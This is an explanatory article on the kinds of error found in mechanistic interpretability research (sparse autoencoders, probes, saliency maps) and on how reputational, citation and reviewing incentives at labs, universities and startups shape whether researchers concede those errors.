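# Incentives to admit or resist error in interpretability research at labs, universities and startups

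## What kinds of error occur in interpretability research, and who is in a position to admit them?

Interpretability research tries to explain how an AI model produces its outputs. Most such models are neural networks, which pass an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, through many layers of simple units called neurons to produce an answer. Training sets the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between neurons, and no engineer chooses them by hand. So the people who build a model can follow every number through it and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer.

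Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to identify a model's internal parts and the computations they carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes it as reverse engineering: researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. This work mostly produces claims about parts, such as "this unit responds to Arabic script", and tools for finding more of them. Researchers have since withdrawn, narrowed or disputed several of the best-known claims, sometimes their own within weeks, and sometimes only after outsiders tested them years later.

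### The basic methods

A saliency map is a picture marking the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to the model's output. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) explains that a researcher makes one by computing the gradient of the output with respect to the input pixels, or how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A good saliency map of such a photograph would highlight the area around the hand.

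A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect one property. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens it to a thermometer inserted into a hidden layer. A researcher might run a few hundred film reviews through a language model, record the activity each one causes, and fit a classifier that separates praise from complaint. If the classifier works, the activity contains information about praise and complaint. This doesn't show that the model uses that information, since a probe can succeed on activity that has no influence on the output.

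The single neuron is an obvious but poor place to look for meaning, because many neurons are polysemantic, which means they appear to respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues give the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. They also found one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

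One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping combinations of neurons. For example, two neurons define a plane, which has room for three arrows set 120 degrees apart, representing Arabic, Korean and Russian text. The arrows interfere with each other slightly, but a passage is seldom in two of these languages at once, so the interference rarely obscures which arrow is active. Sharkey and colleagues think it is unclear whether the hypothesis is fundamentally valid or only useful in practice.

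If superposition is right, the job is to recover the arrows. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model trained to rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. It approximates the activity x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a direction and each f says how strongly that direction is active. Training penalises two things together, the error in the reconstruction and the total size of the f's, so that most of them end up at zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One of these responds to Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the places where the feature was active, and 98% where it was strongly active. When the team removed the feature, the model got worse at predicting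 Arabic text, which is better evidence than the percentages alone because it ties the feature to something the model does.

### Why the claims are hard to check

Nobody has a list of what is inside a network to check a claim about its internals against, whereas a person can check an image classifier's "cat" label by looking at the picture. A network's outputs can't show whether the claim is right either, because two networks can compute the same function in different ways. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports that ten training runs of one language model produced comparably accurate networks, but some did a task with a single attention head (a component that moves information between words), some with two and some with at least three.

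Bricken and colleagues looked for a number they could use to judge whether their autoencoder was working, and admitted that they "have yet to find anything satisfactory". They relied instead on several partial signs, including whether the features looked sensible to a human reader.

One way around the problem is to build data where the right answer is known. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on it. In the more realistic version, where some features are common and most are rare, all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. By this usual measure they would have passed as fairly good SAEs, but three had recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth 43%. The artificial data was built assuming superposition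 and may not resemble a real network, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for one. But the experiment shows that an SAE can score fairly well while missing most of the true features, and no one could have seen this error in a real network, where the true features are unknown.

In these conditions, researchers can easily mistake a plausible explanation for a tested one. Sharkey and 28 co-authors from across the field write that confusing hypotheses with conclusions is "regrettably" commonplace in interpretability research.

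### Four kinds of error

It helps to sort errors by what an author would have to take back.

The simplest kind of error is a wrong result, caused by a bug, a slip in a formula or an unlucky sample. Anthropic's January *Circuits Updates* (2025), one of a series of informal research notes, corrected a recipe for training SAEs. An earlier version had given the range for some initial weights as ±1/n instead of ±1/√n, which for n = 10,000 is a hundred times too small.

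A messier case from the same series concerns "ghost grads", a trick for reviving SAE features that never activate. In January 2024 Anthropic announced that it "works significantly better" than the team's previous fix. In February the team reported a bug that had made the code treat every feature as dead at the start of training. Oddly, fixing it made the training loss worse. The team added that ghost grads were a big improvement on one-layer models but had so far made little difference on larger ones. By March, after further changes and bug fixes, Anthropic no longer saw meaningful gains from several of its earlier improvements, and the January and February posts now include a note that the team's views on ghost grads have changed. As often happens, the error was mixed, partly a wrong result and partly a claim that did not hold for larger models.

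Another kind of error occurs when a method does not measure what its users think it measures. The standard test is to try the method on a null model, a case where there is nothing to find. Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity with the usual analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Saliency maps can still look reasonable after researchers scramble the network's weights, and a probe that classifies film reviews as positive or negative scores above chance on an untrained language model.

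Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A common way to grade an SAE is to have a language model write a description of each feature, then measure how well the description predicts where the feature is active. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models of up to about 7 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In many settings the grades were similar, especially for the larger models. The grades fell to roughly chance when the trained model was fed pure noise in place of words, so they did reflect something, possibly structure in the text that is preserved by a random network. The features themselves also differed, with those from random networks tending to fire on one or a few particular words and those from trained networks becoming less tied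 to single words in the later layers. The result therefore counts against treating a good grade as proof that an SAE has found learned computation, but it does not show that SAEs find nothing.

Another kind of error is stating a true result too broadly. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, use the circle for sums such as "two days after Monday", and respect "a continuous notion of time" in it. In *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested whether the positions between days represent times of day. Mentioning a time of day moved the representation towards the neighbouring day by at most 6.3 degrees, although adjacent days are some 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the model along the circle left its guess about the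 hour of a train almost unchanged, while pushing it in a direction off the circle moved the guess by an hour or two. On this evidence, the circle is real and, so far as anyone has shown, the model does use it for arithmetic, but the gaps between the days do not seem to represent times of day.

The last kind of error is to pursue a whole research programme whose results don't justify the money spent, which can happen even if every paper in it is correct. Sharkey and colleagues cite an attempt to replace GPT-4's own activity with the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Whether that is a failure or an early stage depends on what else the money could have bought, which researchers usually judge by comparing the method with a baseline such as a linear probe. In Google DeepMind's *[Full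 Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* the company's researchers wrote that they were uncertain how useful such work, SAEs included, would be for AI safety, and in 2025 they published negative results on SAEs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also divides errors into four kinds, but by statistical cause: noisy estimates, explanations that fit badly, incompatible explanations that fit equally well, and a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made. The two schemes overlap. For example, an author who reports one of several equally good explanations as *the* mechanism has, in this report's terms, stated a true result too broadly. But a statistical scheme does not easily cover a programme that is merely a bad investment. That may be the hardest of this report's four kinds of error to admit, because the people best placed to judge a programme have usually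 built their work on it.

### Refutation and concession

A refutation is a public result by other researchers that contradicts a claim. Gupta and colleagues, for example, refuted the claim about continuous time. A concession is a public statement by a claim's own authors or organisation that the claim was wrong or too strong. Anthropic's notes on ghost grads are a concession that nobody outside the company forced.

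A refutation can turn out to be only partly right. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same behaviour in a network. A third paper later found that both were partly correct and that their experiments were too different to compare. If the first team had conceded everything when the second paper appeared, it would have conceded too much, so being slow to concede is not always a fault.

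Lan and colleagues also point out that much criticism never becomes a paper. It appears in blog posts, chat servers, social media threads and private messages, where an author can miss it and readers of the original claim will almost certainly not see it.

### Labs, universities and startups

Interpretability researchers at AI labs such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind work for the companies that build the models. The company pays them, their colleagues and managers judge the work first, and the company can decide what they publish. They need not publish in a journal. Anthropic's team, for example, puts its work on its own website and asks readers to treat the informal notes like remarks from a colleague at a lab meeting. The site also includes comments from outsiders, some of whom reviewed early drafts.

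At universities, funding comes largely from public and charitable grants. The French dead-salmon paper, for example, acknowledges national research funding and time on a public computing facility. Anonymous reviewers and hiring committees do most of the judging. The product is a paper, usually with code that others can run.

Startups such as Goodfire and Martian answer to investors and customers. They also publish papers, but they have commercial reasons to keep some methods and test results private, and their customers may judge a tool by whether it seems to help.

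The boundaries between labs, universities and startups are loose. Lan and colleagues include people at Martian, the University of Oxford and the University of Delaware. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, writing on the interpretability site Neuronpedia, brought together Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other groups to replicate and extend work on tracing computations in language models. Non-profit groups don't fit neatly into any of the three settings. When a researcher changes employers, it may also be unclear who should correct their earlier claims.

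### A simple model of the choice to concede

Suppose an author has found a mistake in a published claim and nobody else has noticed. The model that follows is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. Let a be the credit the author loses by conceding, c the credit gained for candour, q the chance that others expose the error if the author keeps quiet, and L the loss if they do. Conceding costs a − c for certain. Silence costs L with probability q and otherwise nothing, so qL on average. An author who weighs only these things concedes when

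a − c < qL.

Suppose an author loses a = 4 by admitting an error, gains back c = 1 for candour, and would lose L = 10 if exposed after staying silent. Conceding then means a net loss of 3, and silence means an expected loss of 10q, where q is the author's estimate of the chance of exposure. Conceding is the better choice when q is above 0.3. If the author puts the chance of exposure at one in five, silence loses 2 on average and is better than conceding. At one in two it loses 5, and conceding is better. If the gain from candour is larger than the loss from admission (c > a), the author concedes even if nobody would ever have found out. If a − c is larger than L, silence is better even when exposure is certain.

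In an AI lab, the term most likely to differ is q, the chance that someone else exposes the error. Heap and colleagues could run their test because anyone can download the models they used. Outsiders cannot rerun an experiment on the internals of a model whose weights a company keeps private, and if that lowers q from 0.4 to 0.1, an author who would have admitted a mistake stays quiet. Informal publication makes admission more likely by lowering a, because a team that presented a result as a remark at a lab meeting loses little by taking it back. With a = 1.5, the threshold drops to 0.05. Anthropic's quick reversal on ghost grads is consistent with this, but equally consistent with researchers simply wanting their notes to be right. Basing a safety decision on a method raises L, since exposure would then damage more than a paper, but it probably raises a as well.

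University work on open models with public code should have a fairly high q, at least where somebody has a reason to check. But c may be low. If reviewers and employers give no credit for candour, c = 0 and the threshold rises to 0.4. The value of a could also be much larger for a doctoral student with two papers than for a professor with two hundred.

For a startup, a can include sales. If a is 8, the threshold rises to 0.7. But customers who relied on a false claim may be angrier than readers of a paper, which could raise L, and doubling L to 20 brings the threshold back to 0.35. We therefore can't use the model to rank the three settings without facts about each.

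The wording of the claim matters too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) recounts a complaint that many heatmaps and visualisations help researchers build intuitions without yielding anything an experiment could disconfirm. Such a claim has a q near zero in any setting. The same is roughly true of a programme that costs too much, because no single experiment would show that it does.

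The model omits authors who may sincerely believe a mistaken claim and so have nothing to concede as far as they know. They need not be deceiving themselves. *The price of knowing how a network computes* finds that estimates from 100 prompts produce false claims 38% of the time when the truth lies near the threshold. The model also omits authors who never check their claims. Running a method on a random network often takes little compute, but an author who doesn't do it never has to choose between silence and concession. Unless the paper reports the check, readers can't tell whether the author skipped it or ran it and found nothing wrong.

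## What does admitting an error cost a researcher?

The model above uses invented numbers for what an author loses by admitting an error and regains by being candid. Researchers in other sciences, mainly psychology and biomedicine, have tried to measure both. Some asked scientists why they had kept quiet about their mistakes, and others counted citations before and after a retraction, a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper.

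### Private doubts

In 2016 the psychologist Dana Carney posted a statement saying she no longer believed in the effects of "power poses" that she had helped to report. Her statement inspired the Loss-of-Confidence Project. Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, who describe the project in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021), invited psychologists to write about a study they had published if they no longer trusted its main result because of their own mistakes. The public response was warm, but by July 2018 the project had statements on only six studies. Seven more came in after the organisers posted a draft of their paper.

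Several statements disclose things that no reader could have found out. Christopher Chabris had reported in 1992 that chess masters recognise positions better when these are shown first to the right half of the brain. He later wrote that he and his co-author had tried several rules for discarding unusual trials and picked an uncommon one that suited their hypothesis. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine, by contrast, learned of their error from a colleague who wanted to use their open data in a workshop and noticed a problem with their statistical model. They looked into it for a couple of days, agreed that the key effect was no longer significant, and asked the journal to retract the paper.

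Rohrer and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey, which 316 scientists completed. 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings, and another 14% weren't sure whether they had. Only 17% of the cases were public, usually in a later paper, a talk or a social media post with no direct link to the original article. About 12% of all respondents, or some 38 people, had lost confidence because of a mistake they took primary responsibility for. That is nearly three times the number of statements from the open call.

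Those who had stayed silent could give several reasons. Most (68%) did not feel sure enough, 46% believed the finding had attracted too little attention to matter, and 33% were concerned about their co-authors' feelings. A quarter lacked a suitable place to publish a correction, and a quarter did not know how to word one. The least common reason, at 24%, was worry about how others would see a correction.

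Respondents did not give fear for their reputation as the main reason for staying silent, though they may have found it easier to report being unsure than being afraid. An author who is unsure can often settle the matter by redoing the analysis, but Rohrer and colleagues point out that this takes time away from new research, which is more likely than a correction to count as a contribution. The survey's organisers recruited through social media and mailing lists, several of them about research methods, so the percentages may not hold for scientists in general.

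### Feared and measured damage

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, tested whether the fear is justified. They asked 281 published scientists, most of them probably psychologists, to imagine that an independent lab had repeated a study on a large scale, found no effect and blogged about it. About half imagined that the study was one of their own that they were proud of, and the rest that it was somebody else's. In some versions the original scientist then admitted online to having probably been wrong, and in others still thought the effect was real. Participants rated the damage from 1 (least) to 5 (most) on 15 items, such as whether other scientists would suspect bad research practices or avoid collaborating.

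Participants who imagined their own study expected damage of 2.87 on average, while those judging somebody else expected 2.24. Those judging somebody else expected less damage if the scientist admitted the error (2.09) than if the scientist refused to (2.38). Those imagining their own study expected almost the same damage whether they admitted the error (2.85) or refused to (2.90). This is only limited evidence that scientists underrate the benefits of admitting error, because the direct test was significant for just one of the four groups of items, suspicion of the scientist's other work.

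The gap between 2.87 and 2.24 may also reflect how the questions were worded. People imagining their own study rated what "other scientists would" think, while people imagining a colleague's study rated what "I would" think. If scientists consider themselves fairer than their peers, or want to look fair in a survey, a gap would appear even if their fears were accurate. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) argues that the fears may be well founded, citing several sources, including a survey in which Americans rated a researcher before and after a failed replication of the researcher's result. Fetterman and Sassenberg note that they had no neutral condition, so their data can't show that a failed replication does no harm. The better supported result is that admitting an error after a public refutation does less damage than denying it.

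Even an exaggerated fear can keep an author quiet, of course, because authors act on the cost they expect.

### Citations after a retraction

Real penalties are harder to study than imagined ones, and most studies measure them by citations. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) examined what happens to citations of an author's earlier papers after a later one is retracted. They took 667 retracted papers from the Web of Science, a large journal index, and traced 45,039 earlier, unretracted papers by the same authors. They compared each earlier paper with others from the same field and year that had gathered citations at almost the same rate until the retraction.

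When somebody other than the authors reported the problem that led to a retraction, their earlier papers received 6.9% fewer citations a year than the comparison papers, and 12.5% fewer after five years or more. There was no significant loss when the authors reported the problem themselves, which happened in only 22% of retractions.

The difference may partly be a reward for honesty, but Lu and colleagues add that errors which authors report themselves may also be milder or easier to explain. The other group includes fraud, so its 6.9% doesn't measure the effect of an honest mistake that somebody else exposes. "Self-reported" also doesn't mean that the authors found the error. Jones and DeBruine would presumably count as self-reporters although a colleague tipped them off. The comparison supports the conclusion that authors who go to the journal themselves, with or without a tip, don't usually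 lose the trust of people who cite their other work.

How the penalty varies with fame also depends on whether the cause was error or misconduct. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) found that a retraction reduced citations to scientists' earlier work by about 10%. Eminent scientists lost more than others after misconduct, but there was no evidence of a difference after honest mistakes. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2013) studied how blame divides within a team, and found that eminent co-authors lose few citations after misconduct. Both results could hold, because readers may well blame a famous scientist's junior colleague for a bad paper while judging a famous culprit more harshly than an obscure one.

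More recent work makes the citation penalty look less certain. *Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations* (2025) found no significant change in citations after accusations of scientific misconduct, either for the accused scholars' retracted papers or for their other work. Both estimates were negative, so a modest loss remains possible. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (2025) examined some 217,000 of the world's most cited scientists and found that 3.3% had at least one retraction, excluding retractions that were clearly not the authors' fault. So a scientist can have a retraction and still have a distinguished career, but this sample leaves out those who gave up research.

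*Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) reports that retracted authors often leave scientific publishing, especially if they have little experience. The study covered nearly 15,000 authors of papers retracted between 1990 and 2015, and about 46% of them stopped publishing around the time of the retraction, according to Briefly's *Retractions can reshape scientists' careers in unexpected ways*. Stopping was more common when the paper was withdrawn for misconduct or plagiarism, or when the retraction drew attention online. Retraction did not necessarily end all of these careers, since many junior authors of any paper soon leave research. Still, the figure suggests that citation studies can miss the researchers who are hurt most, because such studies follow papers rather than people.

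Researchers who stay in research after a retraction seem to keep finding collaborators. Sharma and Mukherjee (2023), in *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network*, found that the collaboration networks of retracted authors changed little over the years compared with those of co-authors who never had a retraction.

Some of the harm to the researcher is emotional. Kovacs, Varga and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the black box of article retractions*, surveyed 97 authors whose papers had been retracted because of data-handling errors, such as miscoding or faulty processing. Nearly half (47%) gave their stress the highest rating on a seven-point scale. Three quarters changed how they worked afterwards, mostly in sensible ways such as double-checking code, but one reported change was never to admit errors publicly. Fewer than 5% of those who received the survey started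 it, and people with the worst memories may have been either more or less likely to respond.

Correcting a paper can be much easier than retracting it. *The tale of a transposition error* (2026) describes the correction of a mistake that did not alter the study's meaning. Its author now looks back on the correction with relief, and adds that admitting an error is far easier in a secure job than on a precarious contract.

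### What silence costs

An author can weigh all this against what they would lose by leaving a doubtful paper alone. Silence would gain them little if other scientists quickly stopped relying on refuted findings, but psychologists are slow to stop.

Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, chose four cases in which a replication provided far stronger evidence than the study it contradicted. One was ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. The classic study had 67 participants and found a huge effect, while the replication had 2,141 participants in 23 labs and found an effect close to zero. Favourable citations made up 79% of citations to the classic study before the replication and 77% afterwards. In 2019, three years after the replication, only 18% of articles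 citing the classic study mentioned the replication. Favourable citations fell somewhat more, from 88% to 78%, for a study claiming that people's facial expressions influence their feelings.

Hardwicke and colleagues also found 45 articles that argued against the replications, and only three of these shared an author with the original study. Other people may therefore defend a study even when its author says nothing.

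Two broader studies of papers from large replication projects had similar results. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared 80 papers in psychology, economics and general science journals. Those that failed to replicate were cited about 16 more times a year than the others, and the gap did not close after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations acknowledged the failure. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (2021) found little sign that citations adjusted after 95 replications in psychology.

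Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, revised this picture with a larger sample. They compared citations to 228 papers before and after each failed to replicate, allowing for the usual rise and fall with age. Citations were 14% lower than expected on average, and the shortfall grew with time. Some of it may reflect a general loss of faith in older methods rather than the failed replications. Still, this is probably the best of the four estimates, because it doesn't compare papers that failed with papers that held up, which may have differed from the start.

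Even so, a 14% drop in citations is small compared with the drop after a retraction. *Self-correction in science* (2022) found that retraction cut a paper's citations to less than half, and Lu and colleagues put the eventual loss at 86% for papers whose authors had reported the error themselves. A paper with 24 citations a year would get about 21 after a failed replication, on Clark and colleagues' average, and three or four several years after a self-reported retraction. The two estimates come from different fields and can't be compared exactly, but the difference is so large that this hardly matters. An author who cared only about citations to that paper would not retract it.

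### Does this carry over to interpretability?

The retraction figures apply least well to interpretability, where researchers publish much of their work as preprints (papers posted online without waiting for a journal) and blog posts, and seldom retract anything formally. They can post a corrected version of a preprint, or add a note to a blog post as Anthropic did with ghost grads, and leave the original in place. Rohrer, in *A self-correcting fallacy*, lists the static nature of academic publications among the obstacles to correction, and this obstacle is much smaller in interpretability. The quarter of silent survey respondents who had nowhere suitable to publish a correction would have had a place to do so in this field. Revising a preprint also isn't associated with fraud, as retraction is, so both the 86% loss and the stress that Kovacs and colleagues recorded probably overstate the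 harm to an interpretability researcher who admits an error.

Corrections that take an author little effort are easy to miss, however, and can leave most readers believing the original claim. In January 2018 a major German weekly reported a psychological finding that a later publication had already corrected. Its journalist corrected the article within a month of being told. Similarly, people who read the first version of a preprint may still rely on a claim corrected in the second if nobody tells them about the change.

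The most common reason for silence in the survey was not being sure enough, and this should apply even more to interpretability researchers. A psychologist who doubts a finding can at least collect more data on the same question, but interpretability researchers often have no agreed way to tell whether an explanation is right. The SAEs that scored well while missing most of the true features are an example. A researcher can therefore honestly remain unsure for years.

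Concern for co-authors may also weigh more, because the field is small enough that most authors know each other, and a co-author this year may be a reviewer or a manager next year. But people in a small field also remember who admitted a mistake and who denied one. Fetterman and Sassenberg's participants judged an imaginary scientist on a single blog comment, and they preferred the one who admitted error. That preference would, if anything, be stronger among people who expect to rely on the scientist's next result. This is a guess, but there is no obvious reason why interpretability researchers would prefer denial.

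Whether citations would decline as slowly in interpretability depends on why the decline is slow. Refuting the ego-depletion study took 23 labs, whereas one person with a downloaded model can sometimes test an interpretability claim in days, so refutations should arrive sooner. But many researchers may not see them, particularly when, as Lan and colleagues complain, so much criticism sits in chat servers and private messages. Clark and colleagues found a penalty that builds up over years, so if a method is popular for only two or three, its authors will have collected most of their citations before the penalty becomes large.

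Citations also matter less to some interpretability researchers than to others. A doctoral student needs them to get a job, but someone at an AI lab or a startup answers to managers who can see the work directly and may value it for other reasons. For researchers at labs and startups, the survey and the rating experiment are therefore more useful guides than the citation studies.

All these studies concern single findings or papers. A team that decides its whole line of research was not worth the money has no faulty paper to correct, and may have to explain to its funders and junior members why the team should work on something else.

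## Do academic rewards favour new methods over checks of existing ones?

Authors worry less about their errors being exposed if nobody checks their work. At universities, most of the people who could check it are students and junior researchers who need publications, and they may get little reward for checking someone else's work. Novelty bias is the tendency of reviewers and employers to reward new methods more than checks of existing ones. If this bias is strong, few people check and errors last longer.

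### How the bias works

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where volunteers review each paper. In 2026 AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, asked reviewers to assess soundness, significance and novelty separately. Suppose a student reruns a published experiment and gets the same result. Reviewers may find the work sound, but it isn't novel, and it may not seem significant if everyone already believed the result. If the rerun gives a different result, the paper is more interesting but harder to defend, because the student must show that the fault lies in the original claim and not in the rerun.

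Supervisors can foresee all this, and part of their job is to look after their students' careers. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, cite figures showing that junior evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS averaged 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. With competition like that, a supervisor who steers a student away from a replication and towards a modest new method is giving sensible advice, even if the field would gain more from the replication.

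In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that machine-learning conferences add a track for refutations and critiques, presumably because they thought the ordinary tracks undervalued such work. But reviewers can also mark a paper down for being too novel. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that randomly assigned research proposals to evaluators, who gave highly novel ones lower scores. So the safest project is probably a new variant of a method that reviewers already know.

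### A simulation with honest scientists

Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 labs to see where such rewards lead if nobody cheats. At each step a lab may test a new hypothesis, which has a one in ten chance of being true, or retest a published one. A test of a new hypothesis is published only if the result is positive, and it then earns 1 point. A replication is always published but earns half a point. At the end of each step an old lab closes and a copy of a high-scoring lab replaces it, sometimes with a small random change in its methods. The copying represents students who set up their own labs and work as their supervisors did.

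Labs differ in effort, e, on a scale from 1 to 100. Careful work takes time, so a lab starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀e in each step. Its power, W, is the probability that it detects a true effect. It reports a false effect with probability

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

All labs begin with W = 0.8 and e = 75, which makes α = 0.05. A new study then has a 12.5% chance of a positive result (0.1 × 0.8 from true hypotheses plus 0.9 × 0.05 from false ones). Since the lab starts a study in only about 63% of steps, it publishes about 0.08 new findings per step. A lab with e = 1 starts a study in every step, and 68% of its new studies are positive. It publishes nearly nine times as many findings, but 88% of them are false, compared with 36% for a lab with e = 75.

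Careless labs take over in the simulation. Smaldino and McElreath tried to prevent this by deducting 100 points from any lab whose finding failed to replicate and by making half of all studies replications. Effort fell more slowly but still ended up near the minimum, because some careless labs escaped detection and produced the next generation of labs.

The paper also reported that when labs could change how often they replicated, the rate rose only to about 8%, but this result was wrong. Florian Kohrt rewrote the model from its published description, without seeing the original code, and got a rate that climbed to nearly 100% before falling again (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023, *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*). A bug in the original code had made every lab use the starting rate instead of the rate it had inherited.

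The points awarded in the model explain the corrected pattern. A careful lab earns a guaranteed 0.5 points for a replication but an average of only 0.125 for a new study, so labs switch to replications. They also do them carelessly, because a sloppy replication gets published as easily as a good one. Once carelessness has raised the success rate of new studies above one half, new studies again earn more points on average. A conference that accepted every replication regardless of quality might therefore get many replications that provide little information.

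Smaldino and McElreath joined Kohrt's paper as co-authors. They also conceded the error in *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'* (2023), published in the original journal. Their main conclusion survived, so conceding the error was probably not painful.

The simulation shows that honest scientists can end up with bad methods, but not how often they do. In interpretability, low effort might mean not testing a method on a random network or not comparing it with a linear probe. An author who skips both checks saves time and is less likely to find a flaw that would leave nothing to publish.

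### Reviewers in a hurry

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, positive results on new hypotheses pass review automatically. Liu and colleagues added reviewers who either assess a paper carefully or judge it by signs of quality that are easy to check. In their version, authors choose between exploratory work and work designed to win acceptance.

In their worked example, acceptance adds 1 to an author's reward, exploratory work subtracts 0.2 and acceptance-seeking work subtracts 0.1. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of acceptance-seeking ones, while hasty reviewers accept 45% and 65%. If all reviewers are careful, exploratory work earns 0.45 on average and acceptance-seeking work earns 0.35. Once more than a quarter of reviews are hasty, acceptance-seeking work earns the higher reward. As more authors switch to it, reviewers have more to check. Once more than half of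 authors have switched, reviewers also do better by being hasty, and the two behaviours then reinforce each other.

The conference accepts as many papers as before, but their scientific value is 40% lower. That figure depends entirely on assuming that an acceptance-seeking paper is worth 0.6 of an exploratory one. If it were worth 1.2, the hasty conference would be better. The result about reform is more useful, because it shows that weak measures can fail once both habits are established. In the example, careful audits are sure to restore good habits only if they cover more than three quarters of submissions.

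Liu and colleagues report that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews for 2026. Their model does not cover checks of earlier work, but rushed reviewing probably hurts these checks more than it hurts new methods, because the value of a check often lies in experimental details, whereas a better score can show the value of a new method. They propose, among other things, paying for successful reproductions, decisive counterexamples and documented corrections, with the same standard of evidence for each.

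### Two explanations of one small network

A dispute about a very small network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, shows how two conflicting explanations can both pass review. Five cards can lie in 120 orders, and one reordering followed by another always has the same effect as some single reordering. Given two reorderings, the network must name that single one. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group, so the task is called group composition.

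Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, claimed that the network multiplies matrices, which are square grids of numbers. It is possible to give each reordering a matrix so that multiplying the matrices for a and b produces the matrix for a and b combined: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network stores such matrices, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores each possible answer c by

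tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where c⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The right answer gets the highest score, because c⁻¹ then exactly undoes a and b combined. The evidence looked good. Two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. When the team removed the part of the neurons' activity that matched ρ(ab) in the larger set, the network did worse than random guessing.

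Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found that the neurons sort reorderings into sets called cosets, such as all those that put card 1 in fifth place. An active neuron rules out one of these sets. There are 25 pairings of a card with a place, and the network can identify any of the 120 reorderings by ruling out the wrong pairings. They found no sign of stored matrices or matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted cosets equally well. The network's error also fell when they made the neurons turn negative values positive instead of cutting them off at zero, which is predicted by their explanation but not by the matrix one.

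ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published the matrix paper in 2023 and the coset paper in 2024. Each described a mechanism that could solve the task and supported it with measurements and experiments. A reviewer of the 2023 paper could hardly have known that another mechanism would fit most of the same measurements, since finding one took a second team a lot of work. Liu and colleagues cite an audit of automated research systems in which accuracy at detecting faults was 53.7% from the manuscript alone and 81.5% with records of how the work was done.

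Both papers also offered something new. Chughtai and colleagues presented a "novel algorithm" and used it to ask whether different networks learn the same solutions. Stander and colleagues presented a complete explanation of the network and left the detailed comparison with the earlier paper to a later section. A paper reporting only that they could not find the matrices would have been a useful check, but it would have given reviewers much less to reward.

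Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found a structure that both teams had missed. The matrices rearrange a small set of arrows, much as the reorderings rearrange cards. In the main example there are five arrows, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and each neuron's input weights depend on where a reordering sends one of them. This structure explains both earlier findings. The weights are made from the entries of the matrices, and they are the same for every reordering in a coset because all of those reorderings send the arrow to the same place.

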